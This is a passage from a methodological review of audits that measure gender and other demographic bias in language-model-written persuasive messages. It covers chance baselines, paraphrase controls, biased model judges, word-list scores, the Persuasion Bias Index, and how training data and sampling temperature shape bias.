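The word list for messages is less convincing. "Home", "support" and "wonderful" were more common for women, but the words more common for men include "hey", "great", "plus" and "neighbor", which are hardly agentic. The difference in the messages probably lies more in phrasing than in single words, or is smaller.

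Together, the checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of the judge, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact size of any model's gap.

### Chance and the total gap

The total gap would be above zero even for a model with no gender bias. Such a model would still write slightly different texts for the two versions, because it chooses words partly at random. Its mean differences would fall a little above or below zero, but the total gap adds their absolute values.

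We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the corrected scores in each category have a standard deviation of 1, though the true value may be lower. With 150 pairs, the standard error of a mean difference is 1/√150, or about 0.082. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average distance from zero is about 0.8 times that, or 0.065. Over 19 categories, a model with no bias would therefore have a total gap of about 1.2.

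If the categories are independent, chance would usually give a total between 0.8 and 1.7, which is below the gaps of 2 to 4 that Pauli and colleagues found. But several categories overlap, since a message that scores high on affection will usually also score high on communal language and liking. Overlap leaves the average chance total at 1.2 but makes extreme totals more common. If all 19 categories rose and fell together, an unbiased model would exceed 3 about one time in 20. The actual amount of overlap must be somewhere between these extremes, so a gap of 4 does not mean twice as much bias as a gap of 2.

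A researcher can measure the chance level without generating new messages by swapping the "female" and "male" labels in a random half of the pairs, recalculating the total gap, and repeating this a thousand times. The recalculated gaps show what to expect if the labels had no effect on the messages, and they account for the overlap between categories.

The number of significance tests raises a similar issue. Testing 19 categories in 13 models takes 247 tests for messages, and the ten models with arguments add 190. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of these 437 tests would be significant even if no model had any bias. But about half of those false positives would favour each gender, so they can't explain why many models leaned the same way on the same categories. They are a bigger concern when someone cites one significant category in one model. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold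 by the number of tests, or to choose a single measure beforehand, such as communal score minus agentic score.

Some audits count how often the answer changes when the gender does, instead of using scores. Chance affects these counts even more than it affects scores. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) ran a medical agent ten times on identical descriptions of invented patients and found that its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an audit of that agent changed the patient's race and 8% of decisions changed, that would be no more variation than identical descriptions produce.

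It would not have shown that the agent was fair, either. For a yes-or-no outcome, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of pairs that differ is

$$\text{share that differ} = \text{average share from chance} + (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of a "yes" for the two groups. Because the bias enters as a square, a moderate one almost disappears. Suppose a model mentions careers in 55% of messages to brothers and 45% of messages to sisters. Chance alone would make 49.5% of pairs differ, and the bias raises this to only 50.5%. The direction of the differences is much more revealing. Among the pairs that differ, about 60% have the career in the brother's message, and a few hundred pairs are enough to show that this is not luck. Pauli and colleagues' mean differences keep the direction, which makes them better evidence than a count of changed answers would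 be.

### Controls that the pairs lack

Pauli and colleagues had no version of the requests that left gender out, so the results don't show how each version differs from the model's usual style. The model may write warmly by default and more briskly for men, write briskly by default and more warmly for women, or do a little of both. Each possibility would need a different remedy. Adding a version with just "my coworker" to each pair would require one more reply, which the judge could compare with the other two. This would show what a user gets by not mentioning gender, though it wouldn't be a perfectly neutral standard, since a model may assume that an unspecified boss is a man.

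A second control tests for the effect of wording. Replacing "female" with "male" changes the words of a request as well as its meaning, and models often respond to trivial rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to any edit.

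Repeating the same prompt does not control for the effect of rewording, because the wording stays the same. In another medical dataset, Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit, two of them to gender, and looked at three decisions by two Llama models. The effect was larger than the random variation in the model's answers in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change about as many words as the edit it is compared with. For two of the decisions, the share of changed answers more than doubled as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the text to 60%.

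This control can still detect a real bias. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, reversed the gender in each and asked a Qwen model for the person's profession. Making the person a woman cut the model's odds of answering "professor" by about 40%. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because its original answer was usually too probable for the shift to change it.

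Pauli and colleagues' main finding probably holds despite this objection. A change of wording might well alter a message, but there is no obvious reason why it should make messages to women warmer in 13 different models. The objection is a more serious problem for the total gap, which counts a shift in any direction. A good extra control would describe the same gender in two ways, such as "my female coworker" and "my coworker, a woman", and check that the resulting messages differ much less than messages to different genders do.

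A November 2026 audit of medical advice, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, includes several such safeguards. It signals identity only through names, using two for each group so that a quirk of one name isn't mistaken for an effect of race or sex. It uses the same random seed for both halves of a pair, which reduces chance variation. It also reports how much the models vary on unchanged prompts and the smallest effect it could have detected, so readers can judge whether finding no difference is reassuring or uninformative. Names would also suit persuasive messages, since few people would write "my female coworker" instead of a name such as "Priya".

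### Judges with biases of their own

Model judges call for caution mainly because they can have the same stereotypes as the models they score. A biased judge used for all 13 models would produce the same false pattern in each, so agreement among the models could not reveal the bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

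In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) generated advertisement pictures that were meant to be identical except for the race or gender of the person shown. They asked three models which of two pictures was more persuasive, showing each pair in both orders. Without racial bias, each of the six racial groups should have made up about 16.7% of the choices. White people made up 27.4% of GPT-4o's choices, 22.0% of a Qwen model's and 18.5% of an InternVL model's. In one case, InternVL preferred the picture of a white woman to that of a Black woman because it looked "more elegant".

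The judges may have preferred the advertisements showing white people partly because those images were apparently unedited. The researchers made the other versions by telling an image model to replace "the white person" with someone of another race. When three text-only judges compared written descriptions of the same advertisements, all three chose the ones showing white people least often.

The gender preferences are harder to explain in this way because they differed from judge to judge. GPT-4o chose the picture with a woman 55.2% of the time and the one with a man 33.0%, while the Qwen model chose men 59.8% of the time. For clothing advertisements, GPT-4o preferred women in pictures but men in written descriptions, so it would be unsafe to measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the results of another.

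In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (October 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues had language models judge whether an advertisement matched a user's search. They kept each advertisement fixed and changed only the group named in the search. One of the judges was a Qwen model that they had trained on 700,000 examples to estimate the probability of a match.

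| Search for jobs for... | Engineering advertisement | Nursing advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| females | 0.270 | 0.871 |
| women | 0.369 | 0.862 |
| males | 0.867 | 0.246 |

The row for "women" controls for wording, which most audits don't do. Changing "females" to "women" moved the engineering score by about 0.10, while changing "females" to "males" moved it by about 0.60, so the judge was clearly responding to gender. The same kind of control undermines the results for age. The engineering advertisement scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", though the two groups largely overlap. It scored 0.106 for middle-aged and older adults, so a study that compared only that group with "young adults" would have reported an age bias about half the size of the wording effect.

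GPT-4o, which was also the judge in Pauli and colleagues' audit, showed the same stereotype in this task. Over ten runs, it called the engineering advertisement a bad match seven times for women and never for men, and the nursing advertisement a bad match ten times for men and never for women. These examples overstate the problem because Wang and colleagues selected cases with large differences. To protect company data, they also altered GPT-4o's counts slightly and shifted the Qwen scores by a fixed amount.

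Neither study shows that GPT-4o misjudges warmth or directness. Their tasks, choosing the more persuasive picture and matching jobs to searches, leave more room for assumptions about people than counting the emotional appeals in a text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) also gives some support for using model judges in comparisons by gender. It reports that judges' ratings match those of male and female raters about equally well, but match white raters better than Black or Asian ones. An audit of messages written for different racial groups would therefore need more checks than one about gender.

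Researchers can test a judge for bias by giving it the same message twice, with "Dear Anna" at the top of one copy and "Dear Adam" at the top of the other. Any consistent difference in the scores for warmth or directness must come from the judge. This is a better test than asking the judge to explain its scores, which is unreliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, with one falsely dated to 1950 and the other to 2025. On factual questions, the newer label raised GPT-4o's preference for an answer by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the date.

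## Counting words and grammar to score a message

A word-counting program always gives the same messages the same score, and it cannot favour a text for its position or its supposed author, as a model judge can. But somebody has to decide which words to count, and the program counts each one regardless of what it means in a particular sentence. Both problems affect Islam's audit of climate messages, which scores tailored messages without a judge.

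The audit covers GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large (the November 2024 version). Each request asked for a 50-word message encouraging a group to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The minimal requests gave only the position, the audience's gender and one of four age groups, for 16 combinations. Each model answered each request once, producing 48 messages in total. The longer requests added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. There were 440 of these per model and 1,320 in all.

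Half the messages address men and half address women, so a gender comparison has 220 messages per group for the longer requests but only eight per group for the minimal ones.

### Odds ratios

For the minimal messages, Islam counted words from nine lists, including agentic, communal, professional and personal (home and family) words. The odds ratio for a list is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{(E_m + 1)/(T_m - E_m + 1)}{(E_f + 1)/(T_f - E_f + 1)}$$

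where *E* is the number of words from that list, *T* is the number from all nine lists, and the subscripts stand for messages to men and to women. A ratio above 1 means that the list's words are more typical of messages to men. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero.

The paper illustrates the formula with the word "driven", which appears 25 times among 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 times among 600 in messages to women. That gives (26/476) ÷ (11/591), or about 2.93, but the paper prints 2.47, an arithmetic error. The paper also interprets the result as the ratio of the word's frequencies, which is actually 3 (5% against 1.67%). The odds ratio is close to the frequency ratio for rare words, but the two differ more for common ones. If words from a list made up 60% of the counted words in messages to men and 40% in messages to women, they would be 1.5 times as frequent in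 messages to men, but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

| Word list | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Communal | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| Masculine | 2.01 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Feminine | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Professional | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Personal | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Leadership | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Standout (such as "superb") | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
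| Ability | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |

All three models used agentic words more for men and personal words more for women. Other word categories don't fit the stereotype. GPT-4o used ability words more for women, Llama used professional words more for women, and two models used communal words slightly more for men.

These ratios come from very few words. The paper doesn't print the counts, but 8 agentic words out of 32 for men and 2 out of 36 for women would give exactly Mistral's ratio of 4.20. A rough 95% confidence interval around that ratio would run from about 1 to 17. If the counts were 7 and 3, the ratio would be 2.6. With the same totals, a list whose words never appeared would score 37/33, or 1.12. That is the ratio printed for Mistral's communal words, so their apparent lean towards men may only mean that Mistral used none.

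The lists also count words that don't describe the reader. "Independence" counts as agentic, and all three printed messages urging older men to support fossil fuels promise an independent America or energy independence. A model might write about that subject more often for men, which would be useful to know, but that differs from describing men as independent. The masculine list includes "guy" and "dude" and the feminine list includes "lady" and "girl", so those two rows partly measure how a message greets its reader.

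The age lists have the same problem, but worse. "Young" counts as energetic and "senior" as frail, so a message scores as stereotyped just for naming the audience given in the request. The calculation also seems to contain an error. Islam compared messages for each age group with those for the other three combined, and the ratio for cold language is below 0.06 for every group in every model. Messages for at least one group must use such words at least as often as the rest do, so four ratios that low are impossible. Warmth also peaks for people over 65 in the text but for those aged 45 to 64 in the table. The age ratios are therefore unusable as evidence.

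### The word-embedding association test

For the longer requests, Islam ranked nouns and adjectives by odds ratio and kept the top ten for each gender. GPT-4o's nouns for men include "market", "trailblazer" and "adventure", and its nouns for women include "comfort", "home" and "turtle". A ranking always produces a top ten, even for a model with no bias. Some entries also go against the stereotype, such as "grandkid" on GPT-4o's list for men and "independent" on Llama's list for women.

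To check whether the lists lean one way as a whole, the audit uses a test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The test relies on word embeddings, which are strings of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The cosine of two embeddings measures their similarity and equals 1 for a word compared with itself.

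Let *A* be a set of career words and *B* a set of family words. The association of any word *w* is its average similarity to the first set minus its average similarity to the second:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

If *X* holds the ten words most typical of messages to men and *Y* the ten most typical of messages to women, the effect size is

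$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all 20 words}}$$

A positive value means the men's words are closer to careers and the women's words closer to family. The scale runs from −2 to 2. When Caliskan and colleagues compared flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, they got 1.50. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes the usual check for chance, which is to reshuffle the words between *X* and *Y* many times and see how often the difference comes out larger than the original.

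Islam ran the test on each model's nouns and adjectives, first with career and family words, then with power and support words. All 12 scores are positive, but they range only from 0.004 to 0.218. The paper doesn't give the result of a reshuffling check or say whether the scores are standardised. If they are, all 12 are small.

Some of the association is circular, because some words are compared with themselves, which raises the scores. The family set contains "home", which is also one of GPT-4o's top nouns for women, "mother", which is one of Llama's, and "child" and "grandchild", which are among Mistral's.

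*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the test can also give a non-zero score for words with no bias, partly because embeddings reflect how common a word is, and that changing the comparison words can change the conclusion. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test can provide evidence of a particular stereotype but cannot prove that no stereotypes exist. GPT-4o's career score of 0.004 for adjectives therefore doesn't show that its adjectives were neutral.

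### The Persuasion Bias Index

Lists of nouns and adjectives say little about how forcefully a message addresses its reader. For that, Islam proposes the Persuasion Bias Index, which adds up three scores for each message:

$$A = \frac{H - L}{H + L} \qquad M = \frac{C - U}{C + U} \qquad I = 0.1 \times \text{number of commands}$$

$$\text{PBI} = A + M + I$$

*H* is the number of high-agency verbs, and *L* is the number of low-agency verbs. *C* is the number of certainty markers, such as "will" and "must", and *U* is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". The agency and certainty scores run from −1 to 1, and the examples show that a message with no relevant words gets 0.

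The verbs come from a lexicon that covers more than 2,000 of them. Researchers first used it on film scripts, where female characters often had less agency and power than male ones, according to *Framing War Across Languages* (2026). *The blame game* (2023) gives "attack" as an example of a verb whose subject is an active decision-maker, and "doubts" and "needs" as examples of verbs with passive subjects.

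One of Mistral's messages to women aged 25 to 44 shows how the scoring works. It begins with "Join the future!", continues with "let's lead the nation", adds that together "we can power our homes and careers", and ends with "Every switch matters."

- Agency: no high-agency verb and one low-agency verb, presumably "matters", so *A* = (0 − 1)/(0 + 1) = −1.
- Certainty: no certainty marker and one hedge, "can", so *M* = (0 − 1)/(0 + 1) = −1.
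- Commands: two, presumably "join" and "let's", so *I* = 0.2.

The total is −1.8, which puts a message telling women to lead the nation among the lowest-scoring tenth for its group.

The agency score is so low because the program apparently missed "lead" and "power". Counting both as high-agency verbs would raise it to (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33, and the total to −0.47. The program also mistakes nouns for verbs. A message to older men gets the highest possible agency score, with "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" highlighted as a high-agency verb. Elsewhere the highlighted verbs include "trips" in "fishing trips" and "waves" in "sun, wind, and waves". Both errors probably occur because the lexicon lists many verbs in the form that follows "she", such as "doubts", so the program matches plural nouns but misses verbs without the final "s".

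Even a correctly identified verb may describe something other than the reader. In "Every switch matters", the subject is a switch. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) found this kind of error when its researchers read a sample of newspaper paragraphs scored with the same lexicon. The program had treated gay people as the subject of "violate" when the subject was homosexual relationships. In that sample, the low-agency labels were mostly accurate, but several high-agency labels were wrong.

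The certainty score can depend on a single word, because most of these messages contain at most one certainty marker or hedge. If that word is "can", the score is −1. The audit prints ten examples with that score, and "can" is the only hedge in each. Yet "we can power our homes" is a confident promise about what people are able to do. Changing "can" to "will" would move the score from −1 to 1, which has the same effect on the index as adding 20 commands.

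Dividing by the length of the text would reduce the effect of any single word on the score. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) used the same lexicon and divided the number of words that signal power or agency by the number of words in the advertisement. Under a similar rule, one "can" in a 40-word message would change a hedging score by 2.5 percentage points.

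### What the index shows for each model

Islam calculated the index only for the longer requests. Many of those messages contain no agency verb that the program recognised: 142 of GPT-4o's 440, 199 of Mistral's and 370 of Llama's. The paper's agency averages exclude these messages, but its averages for the full index match a calculation that gives them an agency score of 0. With those messages scored 0, the gap between men and women breaks down as follows, where positive numbers mean a higher score for men.

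| Model | Agency | Certainty | Commands | Full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral Large | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

Only certainty follows the stereotype in all three models, and the difference is significant in each. Agency adds to the gap only in GPT-4o. Every model wrote more commands to women than to men, but the difference is significant only for Mistral, which averaged 2.30 commands per message to women and 2.10 to men. The full index differs significantly between messages to women and men for GPT-4o and Llama, but not for Mistral.

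Four measures on three models make 12 tests, so a cautious reader would lower the usual 5% significance threshold to about 0.4%. At that threshold, the three certainty results and GPT-4o's full index are still significant, but Llama's index (p = 0.034) and Mistral's commands (p = 0.033) are not.

Messages scoring −1 for certainty outnumbered those scoring 1 by 41 in GPT-4o's 220 messages to women and by 14 in its messages to men. The differences were 70 and 39 for Llama, and 57 and 30 for Mistral. The whole gap in average certainty between messages to women and messages to men therefore amounts to about 30 messages out of 220 in each model.

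The certainty score may reflect communal language rather than hesitancy. Among the ten printed examples that score −1, the phrase "Together, we can" appears in four of the five addressed to women and one of the five addressed to men. Ten selected examples prove little, but counting the phrase across all the messages to each group would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the messages still differ by gender, but in communal language rather than hedging.

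A significant result doesn't indicate whether a difference is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a formula for converting the result of a *t*-test into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For GPT-4o's full index, *t* is 3.15 with 220 messages per gender, so

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}} = 3.15\sqrt{\frac{1}{220} + \frac{1}{220}} \approx 0.30$$

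The same formula gives 0.20 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but Lakens calls these labels arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same field. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 would mean that a randomly chosen message to a man scored higher than a randomly chosen message to a woman about 58% of the time. A reader would probably not notice this difference in a single message, but it could matter in a campaign that sends millions.

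These tests treat the two sets of messages as unrelated, but every message to men has a counterpart with the same age group, region, theme and position. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) lists ignoring such pairing as a common mistake. Comparing each message with its counterpart would remove the variation that comes from the theme and the region. It might show a difference in Mistral's index that the unpaired test missed, or make the null result more convincing.

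### Tone and age

Islam also ran the longer messages through two classifiers (programs trained to label text), one of which scored formality. All three models wrote more formally to women than to men, but only Llama's difference was significant (*d* of about 0.31). The greater formality toward women doesn't fit easily with a simple stereotype of feminine warmth.

The other classifier estimated the probability of 27 emotions and a neutral tone. The gender comparison covers two of the six clean-energy themes, with 20 messages per gender from each model. In Llama's messages about future generations, the average probability of a caring tone was 31% for women and 15% for men, a substantial difference. Its messages about climate policy show a similar one (18% against 9%). Other significant differences are too small to matter, such as a 0.2% probability of sadness against 0.1%. Chance alone would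 make about eight of the 168 comparisons significant. The 25 significant results therefore suggest that some differences in tone are real, but they don't show which ones.

All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to older groups, which many readers would consider ordinary tailoring. The index scores for age vary by model and don't support a general claim that models write more forcefully to the young. GPT-4o's average was highest for people aged 45 to 64, at 0.57, and lowest for those over 65, at 0.34. Mistral's was highest for those over 65. Llama's scores differed little by age, apart from an agency score based on a few dozen messages.

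### Does more context magnify the bias?

Islam concludes that adding a theme and a region to the request systematically amplifies the differences between groups. Testing this claim requires applying the same measure to the same model's messages with and without the added context, but the audit doesn't do this. It reports odds ratios for the nine word lists only for the minimal requests, and top-ten words, association tests, formality, emotion and the index only for the longer ones.

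The paper gives a sound reason for not scoring style and persuasion in the minimal messages, which is that Islam considered the sample too small for stable results. A power calculation shows how small it was. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

messages. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.3, like GPT-4o's, this gives 175 messages per gender, the figure that Naqvi and colleagues also give. With eight per gender, the smallest detectable effect is √(15.7/8), or about 1.4 standard deviations. The formula is slightly optimistic for such small groups, and an exact calculation gives about 1.5.

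If GPT-4o's minimal messages had contained the same bias as its longer ones, a test on them would have detected it less than one time in ten. A constant bias would therefore produce a significant result with the longer requests and no significant result with the minimal ones. The amplification claim may be true, but these data can't show whether it is.

Testing whether a gap has grown takes more messages than detecting a single gap, because the estimates of both gaps are uncertain. Showing growth of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 350 messages per gender under each kind of request. Showing growth of 0.15, such as from 0.15 to 0.30, would require about 1,400. A researcher can easily produce this many by sending the minimal requests repeatedly. But results from hundreds of replies to 16 requests would mainly reflect those 16 requests, so it would be better to vary the wording as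 well.

### Wording is not persuasion

The index is calculated from the text alone, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that readers would find a message more persuasive, despite the index's name. "You must obey. Sign now." would score well for certainty and commands, but few people would find it convincing. If a message gave the price of solar panels and the yearly saving, neither figure would raise its score, although telling models to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive in the large UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

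Islam checked that the index doesn't just measure how positive a message sounds. Its correlation with a standard sentiment score was weak in every model, at 0.13 or less. This doesn't show that the index measures persuasive force, and Islam acknowledges in the limitations section that the measures don't capture changes in belief or behaviour. The higher scores for men therefore mean that messages to men contained fewer words like "can" and, in GPT-4o's case, more verbs that the program labelled as high-agency, not necessarily that those messages were more persuasive.

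### An audit of 1,700 slogans

Word counts can also compare many groups, not just two genders. For *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 100 slogans advertising a savings product to each of 17 audiences. Sixteen audiences were defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education. The other, "any individual", served as a baseline, which Pauli and colleagues' pairs lacked.

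The researchers counted words from four lists: empowerment ("confidence", "ambition"), finance ("dividends", "low fees"), product benefits ("rewards", "cashback") and personalisation ("tailored", "golden years"). For each group and list they calculated a "relative bias":

$$\text{relative bias} = \frac{\text{words found for the group} \,/\, \text{words on the list}}{\text{words found for all groups}} \times 100$$

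Yilmaz and Ashqar report that women, people aged 18 to 25, divorced people, those earning $10,000 to $60,000 and those with only a high school education got the most empowerment language. The results for gender and age look like this:

| Audience | Empowerment | Finance | Benefits | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |
| Women | 14.0% | 5.71% | 5.92% | 4.02% |
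| Non-binary people | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |
| Aged 18–25 | 3.75% | 2.75% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Aged 25–40 | 2.25% | 1.65% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Aged 40 and over | 1.5% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

These numbers are very unlikely to be real word counts. In every column, women's figure is four times men's, the three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2, and the three income groups, which the table above omits, are in the ratio 6:3:1. Separate counts from four different lists would not agree so closely. The figures also don't fit the formula. The empowerment list has 34 entries, so even a group that received every empowerment word in the dataset would score only 100/34, or 2.9%, yet the figure for women is 14%.

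The rest of the analysis doesn't resolve the problem. Yilmaz and Ashqar compared each group with the baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but they don't report the results. Their description of the graphs also contradicts the table. They write that men got more financial and benefits language than women, and that older people got more than younger people.

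The finding that messages for women use more empowerment language is the most believable, because the table and the graphs agree on it and other audits found similar results. "Empowered" is among Llama's top ten adjectives for women in the climate messages, and Pauli and colleagues found "empower" mostly in arguments for women. One of ChatGPT's slogans for women includes "Empowering women, one dollar at a time!", while one for men advertises savings "man-style".

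Researchers disagree about what the word "empower" signifies. Yilmaz and Ashqar list it with "ambitious" and "determined" as a word about personal agency. Islam lists it as a feminine word, with "gentle" and "submissive". Telling women to empower themselves therefore counts as agentic language under one list and feminine language under the other. Publishing the count for each word, as well as the total for each list, would let readers regroup the words and check whether the result holds.

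## Tracing a bias to the training text and checking whether it has grown

A bias in a model's messages often begins with words that appear near each other in the training text, such as "sister" and "fun". Researchers measure how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the words share a passage with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

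Suppose "sister" appears in 1% of passages and "fun" in 5%. If the words were unrelated, 0.05% of passages would contain both, and their PMI would be 0. If 0.1% contain both, the words occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is 1.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up stereotypes from patterns in their training text. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded how often a model preferred the stereotyped sentence. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this score rose most sharply during roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language ability. From about step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when the training text linked its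 words more strongly. This relationship was absent in an untrained model and remained largely intact after later training.

Changing the training text tests its effect on bias more directly than a correlation does. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to an even 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. A model trained on a mixture of two corpora preferred the stereotyped sentence 63.49% of the time, more often than models trained on either corpus alone (60.97% and 61.92%).

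The mixture's worse result may be due to chance. Among ten smaller models trained on identical data from different random starting points, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If the larger models vary as much, two of them would differ by 1.6 points or more about one time in five by chance alone. Some types of bias vary far more than the overall score. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the most and least biased of the ten models were 19 points apart on the other test.

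### How sampling widens a gap

A model's probabilities do not fully determine what it writes, because the software still has to pick each word. Most systems have a setting called temperature, which changes the probabilities before the pick. At temperature τ, the new probability of word *i* is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely words. Suppose the next word in a message to a brother is "career" with a probability of 60% or "fun" with a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, which gives 0.482 for "career" and 0.270 for "fun". Dividing 0.482 by the sum of the two, 0.752, gives "career" a new probability of about 64%.

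| Setting | "career" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

If the probabilities are reversed for a sister, the gap between the siblings is 20 percentage points at temperature 1, 28 at temperature 0.7, and 100 if the software always picks the most likely word. A model that learned the proportions in its training text perfectly could therefore still produce a larger gap than the text contains. An early choice also affects later words, since "skill" and "challenge" become more probable once the model has written "career".

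Two other common settings discard unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a threshold, such as 90%. Neither would normally affect a 60/40 choice between two words, but a 90% threshold would turn a 92/8 choice into 100/0. A fair comparison between a model and its training text therefore starts with sampling at temperature 1 without discarding any words.

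### OLMo and the Dolma corpus

Marion Thaler and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *How far can bias go?*, using OLMo 7B, a 2024 model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted gendered words, such as "he" and "her", in sentences that named the occupation. Female words were more common than male words for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, 84.8%.

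They then wrote 23 prompts about each occupation, 13 neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. They tested three versions of the model: the base model, one with instruction tuning (SFT), and one with preference tuning as well (Instruct). Each version answered each prompt 50 times under each of four sampling settings, for a total of just over 3 million responses. The researchers counted a response as female or male only if all its gendered words were of that gender, and discarded the rest.

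Their amplification score compares women's share of the responses about an occupation, GP, with women's share in Dolma, TS, and averages the difference over all the occupations:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{220}\sum_{o=1}^{220}(GP_o - TS_o)$$

A second score measures how far each occupation is from an equal split, in either direction. A score of 0.25 means that women's share differs from 50% by an average of 25 percentage points.

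| | Women's share compared with Dolma | Distance from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 0.25 |
| Base model | −8.52 points | 0.35 |
| SFT | +10.53 points | 0.21 |
| Instruct | +27.12 points | 0.25 |

The base model slightly exaggerated the shortage of women in Dolma. Instruction tuning more than reversed this exaggeration, and preference tuning raised women's share further, so that the Instruct model over-represented women in most occupations.

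The amplification formula tracks women's share, not stereotyping. Suppose women are 10% of roofers and 80% of nannies in the training text, but 0% and 90% in a model's output. Both stereotypes have grown, but the two changes cancel out and the formula gives zero. The sign can also mislead, because the paper labels positive values as amplification of bias. By that label, the base model reduced bias, although the paper rightly describes it as making women's under-representation worse.

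The distance score would detect the imbalances for roofers and nannies, but it ignores their direction. Dolma and the Instruct model both score 0.25, even though one leans towards men and the other towards women. Neither score directly measures whether a model still assigns men and women to different jobs, which depends on how much women's share differs between occupations.

The increase in women's share varied by sector. Between the Dolma training text and the Instruct model, women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences, from roughly 26% to 78%, but by only 10 points in construction, from roughly 13% to 23%, and 7 points in installation and repair. Tuning removed the general shortage of women, but the model still portrayed manual workers mostly as men.

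The base model's 8.5-point difference is weaker evidence of amplification than one would expect from the number of responses, because part of it may come from measuring the corpus and the output in different ways. In Dolma, a sentence such as "The plumber told her the price" counts towards female plumbers, although "her" is not the plumber, whereas most of the prompts ask for text about the worker. Part of the apparent effect of tuning may also come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences while the tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person".

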